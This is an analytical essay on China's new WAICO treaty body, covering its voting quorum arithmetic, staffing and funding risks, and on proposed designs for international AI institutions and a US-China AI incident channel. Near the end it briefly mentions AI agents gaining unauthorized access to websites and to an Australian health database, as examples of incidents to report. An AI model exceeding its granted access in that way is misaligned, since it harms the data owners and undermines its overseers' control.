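China, which does not belong to most Western-led AI forums, has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with no members from the G7 or the EU. Washington's three objections to UN bodies apply equally to a treaty that its main rival designed.

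### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China's stated reason was to answer the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

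Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The members as of 31 July appear below, grouped by region as in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

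| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
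| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The total had reached 38 by 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a press conference that day, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population and land. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and China alone has more than 40 per cent of the members' combined population. Several governments that often side with Beijing on AI are not on the list. India and Egypt voted for Russia's draft resolution in November but were not among the 37, and neither was Singapore, which has one of South-East Asia's strongest AI industries. At least 96 of the 134 members of the developing countries' bloc at the UN are outside WAICO, which has 38 founders.

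### Is the treaty in force?

Under Article 15, the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. This figure and most of the provisions described here come from an analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, who teaches public international law at the University of the Aegean. Three is a very low threshold; the WHO's pandemic agreement needs sixty.

China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the Standing Committee of its legislature approved on 6 November 2026, according to the published decision. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree, the Russian state news site Vesti.ru reported on 18 November. Under the decree, the Russian foreign ministry was to notify China, which as depositary collects and counts the ratifications.

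The Russian business site Klerk.ru says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the decree and names no third state that has ratified. Russian government decrees normally take effect seven days after publication, so one published on 18 November would take effect on the 26th. Klerk.ru has therefore probably given the treaty the decree's date. A third government may have ratified quietly, but the treaty's entry into force is unconfirmed until China announces one. On 9 November Guo was still describing preparations to set up the organization.

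### What WAICO may do

Article 2 gives the organization four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to widen cooperation under fair and non-discriminatory conditions, to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not, and to deal jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI. WAICO is to run a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers, help members build their skills, and encourage open-source development. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

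These tasks include no power to license a developer, inspect a data centre or stop a project. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That would be a bold reading of a mandate to align and coordinate, but an organization's members can vote to adopt one. In 2018, for example, the OPCW's members voted that it could identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

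The treaty creates only two organs: a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. WAICO has no smaller governing board, so no equivalent of the IAEA's designated seats. China and Lesotho have one vote each.

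### The voting arithmetic

Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to be present before the Council can decide anything. The Council then tries to reach consensus. If it cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting decides.

The quorum is two-thirds of the 29 members, which rounds up to 20. If exactly 20 members attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras writes that any 13 members could carry a decision, but he seems to have rounded 13.33 down, and 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because 13 out of 19 is 68 per cent. If all 29 members voted, a decision would need 20 votes.

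Magliveras also warns that a single vote could carry a decision if WAICO had three members. This seems to come from the same rounding. The quorum would be two, and two-thirds of two is 1.33, so both members present would have to vote yes unless one abstained, in which case a single vote would be enough.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if all members vote | Votes that block a decision if all members vote |
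|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

In a 38-member WAICO, 18 states could therefore decide for all the others at a poorly attended meeting. But if 13 members know they will lose, they can block the decision by staying away, which leaves 25 present and the Council one short of a quorum.

The treaty does not specify who decides that every effort at consensus has failed. The Chairperson probably will, but Magliveras finds no description of the Chairperson's powers, which the Council will presumably define in its rules of procedure. An early vote favours a confident majority, while repeated delay gives a few members something close to a veto. A state therefore cannot judge how safe it would be in WAICO until it sees those rules.

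### The advantage of ratifying early

The Council sets the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues, so it matters who is on the Council when it adopts them. If a third state ratifies and the others are slow to follow, China and Russia would together have a quorum and a two-thirds majority. On paper, they could adopt all of these rules against the third member's wishes or in its absence. Members that joined later would need two-thirds of the votes, or a consensus that included China and Russia, to change the rules.

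China has good reasons not to do this. It has presented WAICO as an organization for the Global South, and a rulebook written by two governments would make that hard to believe. Other signatories could also respond by not ratifying. Magliveras raises a related risk, that WAICO starts with three members and fails to grow, which would make it little more than a bilateral arrangement. The Council's first session will show how China intends to use its head start. If the Council waits for most signatories to ratify before it adopts the rules, or adopts them provisionally, the concern about two governments writing the rules largely disappears.

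### Could China capture its own organization?

WAICO's members agreed to purposes that China largely drafted, so Chinese leadership is not capture in itself. It would become capture if China used the organization in ways that contradict the treaty, and China's interests could conflict with the treaty's purposes on at least two points.

One is the matching platform. China is the only member that builds the most capable AI models, so most of the advanced products on offer will be Chinese unless WAICO invites suppliers from elsewhere. A government that wants a system to read X-rays might be well served by a Chinese one, but it should also see the Korean and French alternatives. A platform that listed only Chinese companies would be hard to reconcile with the promise of a fair and non-discriminatory environment.

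The other is open-source development, where the open release of Chinese models suits both China and WAICO's poorer members. If Beijing restricted such releases to keep an advantage, the Council would have to choose between defending the treaty's goal and siding with China. Silence would be fairly good evidence of capture, though members might also stay silent because they need Chinese help with other things.

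SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capacity and that the organization's design resembles the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction projects abroad. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by default. Members could adopt those standards without a vote, because engineers trained in Shanghai on Chinese systems would go home and recommend what they know, and their countries' later purchases would have to be compatible with those systems. Chinese companies gained influence at the ITU in a similar way.

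Countries also adopt American systems by default, through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and no treaty gives them a vote on those systems. WAICO may give a government with no AI industry more say than it has now. The better measure of WAICO's independence is whether members can use it to get terms that China would not have offered them individually.

### Only one frontier state

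In WAICO, only China has reason to fear being outvoted by states without advanced AI. The other members could adopt a decision that China opposed, and if all 38 members voted, China would need 12 allies to block it. China evidently accepted this risk when it drafted the treaty. It can expect to win most votes among governments that receive its loans, technology and training, and the Council cannot give orders to Chinese laboratories.

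The risk could grow if members took the language about sharing technology more seriously than Beijing does. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa might ask for cheap access to computing power, and a majority could write the demand into a decision. China could still ignore a non-binding text, but doing so would be embarrassing in an organization it founded to close the gap. Such resentment has been uncommon at the UN because poorer countries direct their demands at the West.

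The same objection would apply much more strongly to the United States if it sought to join. As the 39th member, it would need 13 other governments to join it in blocking a decision, and none of its G7 partners belongs to the organization. Even a president who favoured international AI rules would find it hard to recommend joining on those terms. But the United States loses little by staying out, since the treaty binds only its members.

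Leaving would also be straightforward for members, on clearer terms than the WHO's. Article 17 requires at least a year's written notice, and a member that leaves still owes what it owed before.

### The staff in Shanghai

Magliveras describes the Council's rules in some detail but does not say how the head of the Secretariat is chosen or whether staff may take instructions from governments. SESEC wrote soon after the signing that WAICO was still working out its leadership. The staff rules will matter more than usual because China is the host, the founder, the strongest member and probably the largest source of qualified recruits.

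Every foreign official will need a Chinese visa, and Chinese staff will remain subject to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A promise of independence in a staff contract would be hard to reconcile with that duty. Chinese staff also have reason to doubt that an international post would protect them, after the arrest of Interpol's Chinese president. Other host governments also use their control over visas. In 2025 the United States refused one to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who was due to attend the UN General Assembly in New York.

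Partisan staff could do less harm at WAICO than at an inspectorate, since the Secretariat will not enter laboratories or guard trade secrets. It will still learn what members want to buy, which suppliers they are considering and where their systems are weak. Staff will also prepare drafts on standards, and a small delegation may not have an engineer who can spot a slanted one. A limit on the number of Chinese officials, a head from outside China and a ban on staff seconded by the host would each reduce these risks, but they would also make the organization slower and more expensive to set up.

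### Who pays

Members pay annual dues on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also consider their level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the treaty uses this model. Because the class system caps what the largest members owe, China's dues may be modest relative to its economy.

Other sources of money could then matter more. Under Article 9, WAICO may accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and others, provided that the Council approves them and they do not distort the organization's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

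These two conditions would be stronger if the donor's home state could not vote on the gift. A Chinese AI company could offer to fund training courses that use its own models, and China could vote to accept. Magliveras mentions no rule against this and no duty to publish donations. He also presumes that "governments" means non-member governments. If so, extra money from the Chinese government might not need the Council's approval under this clause, although it is the contribution most likely to buy influence. A few sentences in the financial regulations could close that gap.

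### The case for WAICO, and the doubts

Defenders of WAICO can point to its openness. Any state may apply, the treaty sets no political conditions, and its Council can admit a new member over some members' objections, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention lets a single party block an outsider from joining. WAICO's openness does not extend to Taiwan, which none of the first 37 members recognizes as a state.

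Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said every nation needed a seat at the table and AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence shows that the UN's leadership did not see WAICO as a hostile competitor. It is weak evidence that WAICO will be neutral, because he was commenting on its origins before it had staff, rules or a budget, and his remark about a handful of countries could also apply to China.

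Some analysts expect WAICO to influence the UN more than support it. Magliveras cites Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of May 2026, which suggests that China will use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions. He goes further and asks how the UN's scientific panel could ignore WAICO's rules if governments told it to draft a legal instrument. The panel has no such task, since its reports must avoid prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a more realistic channel, because its co-chairs will look for common understandings in 2027, and a text that 38 governments had already agreed on would be a convenient starting point.

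Those governments would still have to vote together at the UN, and they don't always do so. Zambia signed the WAICO agreement in July and abstained on Russia's draft four months later.

The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, argues that the West tends to dismiss the organization as a show because no G7 or EU country has joined. The article warns that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority, which is plausible because companies and ministries often follow voluntary standards when they have no others. The organization's first guidelines and training contracts will therefore be better evidence of Chinese influence than its voting records, especially if the Council decides most things by consensus.

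## Rules proposed to protect an international AI body from capture

WAICO gives each member one vote and has left most of its rules on staff and donations for later. Designs for a body that would include both the United States and China mostly begin instead with how much control the strongest states need before they will join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of earlier security agreements, leaves that question open and lists the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI nations among the subjects for future work.

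### What the body would do

A state needs more protection against an inspector than against a committee that writes reports. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, much as the UN's AI panel now does. Another would set safety standards and might monitor compliance, perhaps by inspecting large data centres. A third would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would run joint safety research. Ho and Barnhart work at Google DeepMind, which an inspecting body would have to oversee.

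Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. The agency would copy the IAEA's bargain, in which states accept limits on dangerous uses of a technology and get help with peaceful ones. AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a government can copy a trained model onto a few disks.

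GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* recommends a system that would keep foreign officials further from companies. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation meets agreed standards. Other governments could then refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips. The organization's staff would examine laws and regulators, so they would see fewer trade secrets, but they would depend on each government to be honest about its own companies.

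The most ambitious designs would stop the development of the most powerful AI or put it under joint control. They give the United States and, in one case, China much more power than an ordinary UN member has.

### Designated seats and vetoes

An AI body could reserve board seats for the states with the most capable models, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. Ranking states would be harder than in the nuclear field, where the leading states have changed little in decades. A company can enter or leave the top group of AI developers within a year, and governments would argue over which tests to use to measure capability.

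A veto offers more protection than a reserved seat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor training above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the higher limit.

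Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt more quickly. But if the United States and China must both agree, either can block any change. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable every year, so the limit would need to fall over time. If the two governments could not agree on a new limit, the old one would stay in force and gradually permit more dangerous systems. One remedy would be a limit that falls automatically each year unless both governments vote to keep it.

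The two-state council also doesn't help the other 190 or so governments, which would have to follow rules written by two rivals. Scher and colleagues would admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. They concede that their plan creates some "pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more.

### The IMF's 85 per cent

A member's votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend mostly on its quota, the sum it pays in. A simple majority of votes settles most questions, but the largest ones, such as a change in quotas, need 85 per cent of all votes. The United States holds about 16.5 per cent, so the other members cannot reach that threshold without it. China, with about 6 per cent, cannot block these decisions alone.

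The IMF's founding treaty required 80 per cent of votes to pass an amendment. Members raised the threshold to 85 per cent in 1978, when the American share was slipping below the 20 per cent the United States needed to keep its veto under the old rule. A threshold that looks neutral can therefore protect one state, and members may have to adjust it as shares change.

This arrangement protects the United States well against capture by others, but it also lets Washington hold up reforms that nearly everyone else wants. In December 2010 IMF members approved a package that moved votes towards emerging economies, including China, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Meanwhile China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 75 per cent. Frustration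 with the IMF was probably one of several reasons China created the bank. An AI body with fixed American privileges could also push Beijing towards its own institutions, and China already has WAICO.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends basing a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the rules of Intelsat, the space-race organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work.

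Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. New members could take at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. But 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, which would have left the United States without a majority. A starting share of 61 per cent would have left it with 50.6, so 60.1 is probably an error for 61.0.

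At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

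The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent, and management gradually passed from COMSAT, a private American company, to Intelsat.

Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept unequal votes when the leading state offers them something they cannot build themselves, but it is weaker evidence about rivals. The United States kept the negotiations out of the UN because it expected developing countries to insist on equal votes and feared that the Soviet Union would stall. The Soviet Union launched its own network in 1971, which stayed small. China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, so the AI race could continue largely unchanged if an international project did not include China.

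MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty, which he describes as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its details. Members would have votes in proportion to the shares they buy in the project. The United States would get 52 per cent, and eight other founders, all American allies, would get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. China could join, but not as a founder.

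Under Forethought's proposal, most questions would be settled by a simple majority, and the United States would hold enough votes to decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. Forethought says it limits allies' influence to a few decisions to make the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

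The draft lets companies own equity but not vote, so their purchases could raise the American share of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could reach a two-thirds majority alone, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American share at 52 per cent of the votes, whoever buys the equity.

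Voting rules cannot stop a host government from seizing a data centre. The plan would therefore spread data centres across the founders' territory, with half in the United States, and give all founders' leaders access to switches that shut the centres down. It would also split the encrypted model into pieces, so that unlocking it would take at least two-thirds of the founders. These protections are more convincing than promises, but if each founder could use its switch alone, New Zealand could halt a project that it had no power to block by vote.

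### Two majorities at once

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a precedent for a double majority. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even those that vote against it. Originally, two-thirds of the members voting had to approve, and those in favor had to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 members agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

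An AI treaty could adopt either version of the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, with computing power in place of consumption. The original version would protect the biggest users. The later one protects groups of countries, so the United States could still lose if most other rich countries supported a measure. Members have so far reached consensus on the changes the rule covers, so the protocol shows that governments will sign such a rule but not how it works in a bitter dispute.

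### A body with thirty members

Suppose an AI body consists of the United States, China and 28 states that build no frontier AI, and all of them vote. A measure needs 16 votes to pass by a simple majority and 20 by a two-thirds majority, so 15 members can block it under the first rule and 11 under the second. To block a measure together, the United States and China would need 13 allies under a simple majority rule and 9 under a two-thirds rule.

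For votes weighted by computing power, the example uses rough figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and may have missed more in China than elsewhere. The example divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among the other 28 states, giving each about 0.36 per cent.

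| What a measure needs | 28 others for; US and China against | US and 15 others for; China and 13 against | China and 19 others for; US and 9 against | US and China for; 28 others against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 members | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 20 members | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| More than half of computing power | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 85% of computing power | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
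| 16 members, including both the US and China | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 16 members with more than half of computing power | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A duty to share technology would probably divide members as in the first column. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds would not help the two AI powers there, because few other members would vote with them. The higher threshold does help China in the second column, where it has thirteen allies.

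Weighting votes by computing power stops the 28 members other than the United States and China from imposing anything, but it gives one state control of the body. With 75 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass a measure against all 29 other members. An 85 per cent threshold prevents that, but whether China has a veto then depends on rounding, because the other members together hold exactly 85 per cent. China would have a veto with 15.1 per cent of the world's computing power and none with 14.9, so a single new data centre could decide whether it has one.

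If the American share were capped at 40 per cent, as it was in Intelsat, and the spare votes went to the other members in proportion to their computing power, China's share would rise from 15 to 36 per cent and the 28 small states would have 24 per cent between them. Under a simple majority, the small states would decide every dispute between the two powers. The United States would need twelve of them to win against China, and China would need seventeen to win against the United States. Under a two-thirds rule, each power would have a veto, because neither could get more than 64 per cent without the other.

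Computing power is also hard to count. An American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf could count for the United States or for its host country. Governments would have to declare military computers that they prefer to hide. The most serious problem is that a body meant to slow a dangerous race would give states extra votes for buying more chips.

The last two rows show why Washington and Beijing would want different double majorities. If a measure needs 16 members with most of the computing power, the United States can block anything and China can be outvoted, so China would have little reason to sign. If both must agree, neither can be outvoted, but the body cannot restrain either without that country's consent. This rule also protects the other 28 members, since the two powers would need fourteen of them to pass a measure.

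Limiting the vetoes to a short list of binding orders would reduce the risk of paralysis, since the body could still publish findings and adopt its budget by ordinary majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting surprise inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop them within 12 hours. In the example, 23 of the 30 members would have to object. Under this rule, an inspector could enter an American or Chinese laboratory against its government's wishes, so both governments would probably resist it.

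### Rules for staff

Ho and colleagues want to clearly separate the experts who assess the evidence from the officials who pursue their states' interests. They also want broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and a majority of scientists in the working groups. Hiring on merit should make those groups more competent and their findings harder to dismiss. But many of the best-qualified people in AI work for the American and Chinese companies that the body would monitor, so a strict merit rule could fill it with those companies' former employees.

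If the body banned secondment and employed its inspectors directly, as the UN did for UNMOVIC, governments would lose the most obvious way to place their own people in it. The body would also have less expertise, because AI companies pay far more than the UN does and specialists' knowledge goes out of date quickly. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, which brings in newer skills and stops one group from settling into the organization. But officials who must leave also have to think about their next job, which may be with their government.

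Cooling-off periods address that temptation by barring officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. The European Union's experience is discouraging. José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, joined the bank Goldman Sachs in 2016, two months after his 18-month restriction ended. The EU later extended the period to three years for former Commission presidents. An international body would struggle to enforce even a long ban against a government that wanted its official back. The body could withhold part of the pension of anyone who broke the ban, or pay former inspectors during the ban so that they don't need the barred jobs.

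Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one official to invent or hide a finding. They do less against theft, since one disloyal member is enough to copy a file. If every report needed the signatures of both an American and a Chinese inspector, either government could block a finding from inside the team, much as each of the three secretaries Khrushchev proposed for the UN could have blocked its decisions. Letting inspectors record a dissent but not stop a report would avoid this.

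States could keep the right to refuse individual inspectors, as they can at the IAEA, but a cap on refusals would stop them from removing everyone who knows their programme well. For example, a state might be allowed to reject up to a fifth of the proposed inspectors each year. It could still use those refusals on the inspectors it most wanted to keep out.

Another approach relies less on international staff. Scher and colleagues would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither government would have to trust the other's nationals to report honestly. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and devices on the chips could later do more of the monitoring and reduce the need for visits. The plan would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.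 Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might check large training runs without exposing secrets. Both sides would have to examine the software, since whoever wrote it could hide a way to spy in it.

Independent verification would work poorly for a country without large intelligence services. If American and Chinese findings conflicted, Kenya or Brazil would have to decide whom to believe. An international team could still be valuable as a third opinion, even if the two powers relied on their own findings.

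### Limits on mandate and money

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an organization that would start as a forum for debate and take on more regulation as support grew, with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Such an organization would be easy to start, but Washington fears this kind of growth when it votes against non-binding UN texts. A government worried about capture would prefer a closed list of tasks that members could extend only by ratifying an amendment.

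Ho and colleagues would limit their governance organization mainly to advanced systems that pose significant global risks. They acknowledge that this boundary is hard to set, because frontier models from a year earlier may already be outdated and widely available. A treaty can let the board update technical limits within a set range and require ratification for new powers. Members would still argue over which changes are technical. The OPCW's dispute over assigning blame in Syria was about this kind of distinction, so the treaty should also specify who decides how to interpret it.

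An international AI body should also limit how much of its budget any one state provides. The UN caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent, which the United States pays, and China now pays about 20. A cap stops one state from dominating the budget, but it does not make the organization independent, since the United States and China could together withhold about 42 per cent of the money. A lower cap would spread the burden, but either poorer members would pay more or the staff would have less to spend.

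Caps on dues also do not cover gifts, such as the computing power and access to unreleased models that an AI body would need and companies could supply. Ho and colleagues warn that a joint safety project might struggle to get enough access to models. A company could grant access and threaten to withdraw it after a critical report. The rules would therefore have to assign such help a monetary value, count it towards a donor's cap and make the developer's access obligations binding before any inspection begins.

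Outside reviewers could check whether the staff treated similar countries alike, as Interpol's complaints commission checks individual files. They would need access to rejected drafts, inspection records and the reasons for hiring decisions. If the assembly that runs the body also elected the reviewers, a bloc that captured the assembly could capture the reviewers too. A court or a group of scientific academies could choose some of them instead. Those reviewers would be harder to control but might know less about inspection. Governments would still decide whether to act on the reviewers' report.

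### Expiry and exit

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. MacAskill's draft requires permanent arrangements by 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. Intelsat's interim period helped its smaller members because the United States had promised them a new negotiation, and it lost its majority in that negotiation. But in AI, the leading state might gain enough power during the interim to ignore such a promise.

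An expiry date can end an agreement that works. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could require a review after five years and let the rules continue unless a large majority votes to end them. This would make a captured body harder to close, so members would also need a way to leave.

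*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats withdrawal as part of a treaty's design and cites arms treaties going back to the 1922 limits on warships. The 1922 treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required six months' notice, and the United States used that provision to leave in 2002. North Korea already had much of the technology it needed for a nuclear weapon when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and it tested one in 2006.

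A long notice period for withdrawal gives the other members time to respond, but a state that believes a rival has captured the body will not want to wait two years. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leading state could therefore lose its whole advantage during a six-month notice period. A treaty might let a state leave quickly but require it to admit inspectors until the notice period ends, though no rule could force a determined government to comply.

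### Reasons to join without frontier AI

Rules that protect the United States and China usually leave the other members with less influence, so those members will want something in return. Ho and colleagues suggest access to AI technology and computing resources, financial help with adopting the standards, and restrictions on imports from countries that stay out. GovAI relies heavily on import restrictions. The threat would be effective if the largest markets applied it together, but a country that joins only to keep selling its goods has not been persuaded that the rules are fair.

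Scher and colleagues propose offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For countries that refuse, they accept sanctions and, if needed, action to disrupt dangerous development. A state outside the council might see this as little different from coercion by two great powers.

MacAskill's draft gives countries in good standing 10 per cent of the profits, half split equally among them and half divided by population. If every other country took part, each would get less than 0.03 per cent of the project from the equal half. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get somewhat less than 1 per cent in total. That could still be a great deal of money if AGI transformed the economy, but it gives India almost no say over the project.

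Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting AI companies continue developing AGI and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. It also calls for stronger corporate governance and less risk of expropriation. Investors could join without waiting for a treaty, which is useful if AGI arrives soon. But the plan would help people with savings more than poor countries, and a company's home government could still control its technology.

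Ho and colleagues accept that smaller groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They warn that clubs of aligned countries decide more easily but may find it harder to bring in others later. WAICO adds to this difficulty because it now competes for some of the countries outside the club.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also begun to cooperate without an organization. Along with the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports the White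 House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, but the Chinese announcement suggests they had not.

The agreement avoids all three objections because it has no votes to lose, no international staff and no director-general for a rival to control. Each government decides what to tell the other and can stop at any time. But this also means neither can check whether the other's reports are true or complete.

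In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that the US and China each still need a domestic system that makes major companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on when to notify each other, for example after an AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The threshold for notification would have to be low enough to include early signs of danger without producing so many warnings that nobody reads them.

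Triolo also said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning about a cyberattack may reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. Governments therefore have reason to share too little, even without inspections. A channel can also fail when both sides most need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

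The talks have moved a little further since September. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither promise comes with a way to verify it.

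Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. If he is right, a treaty with inspections is far away. The channel could still let both governments practice on a smaller version of the same problem, if they compare their accounts of incidents that both can see. The breach of Hugging Face and the agent in Australia's health database would have been suitable cases, though the second also shows the limits of a channel between two states, because Australia would have had to rely on Washington to inform it.
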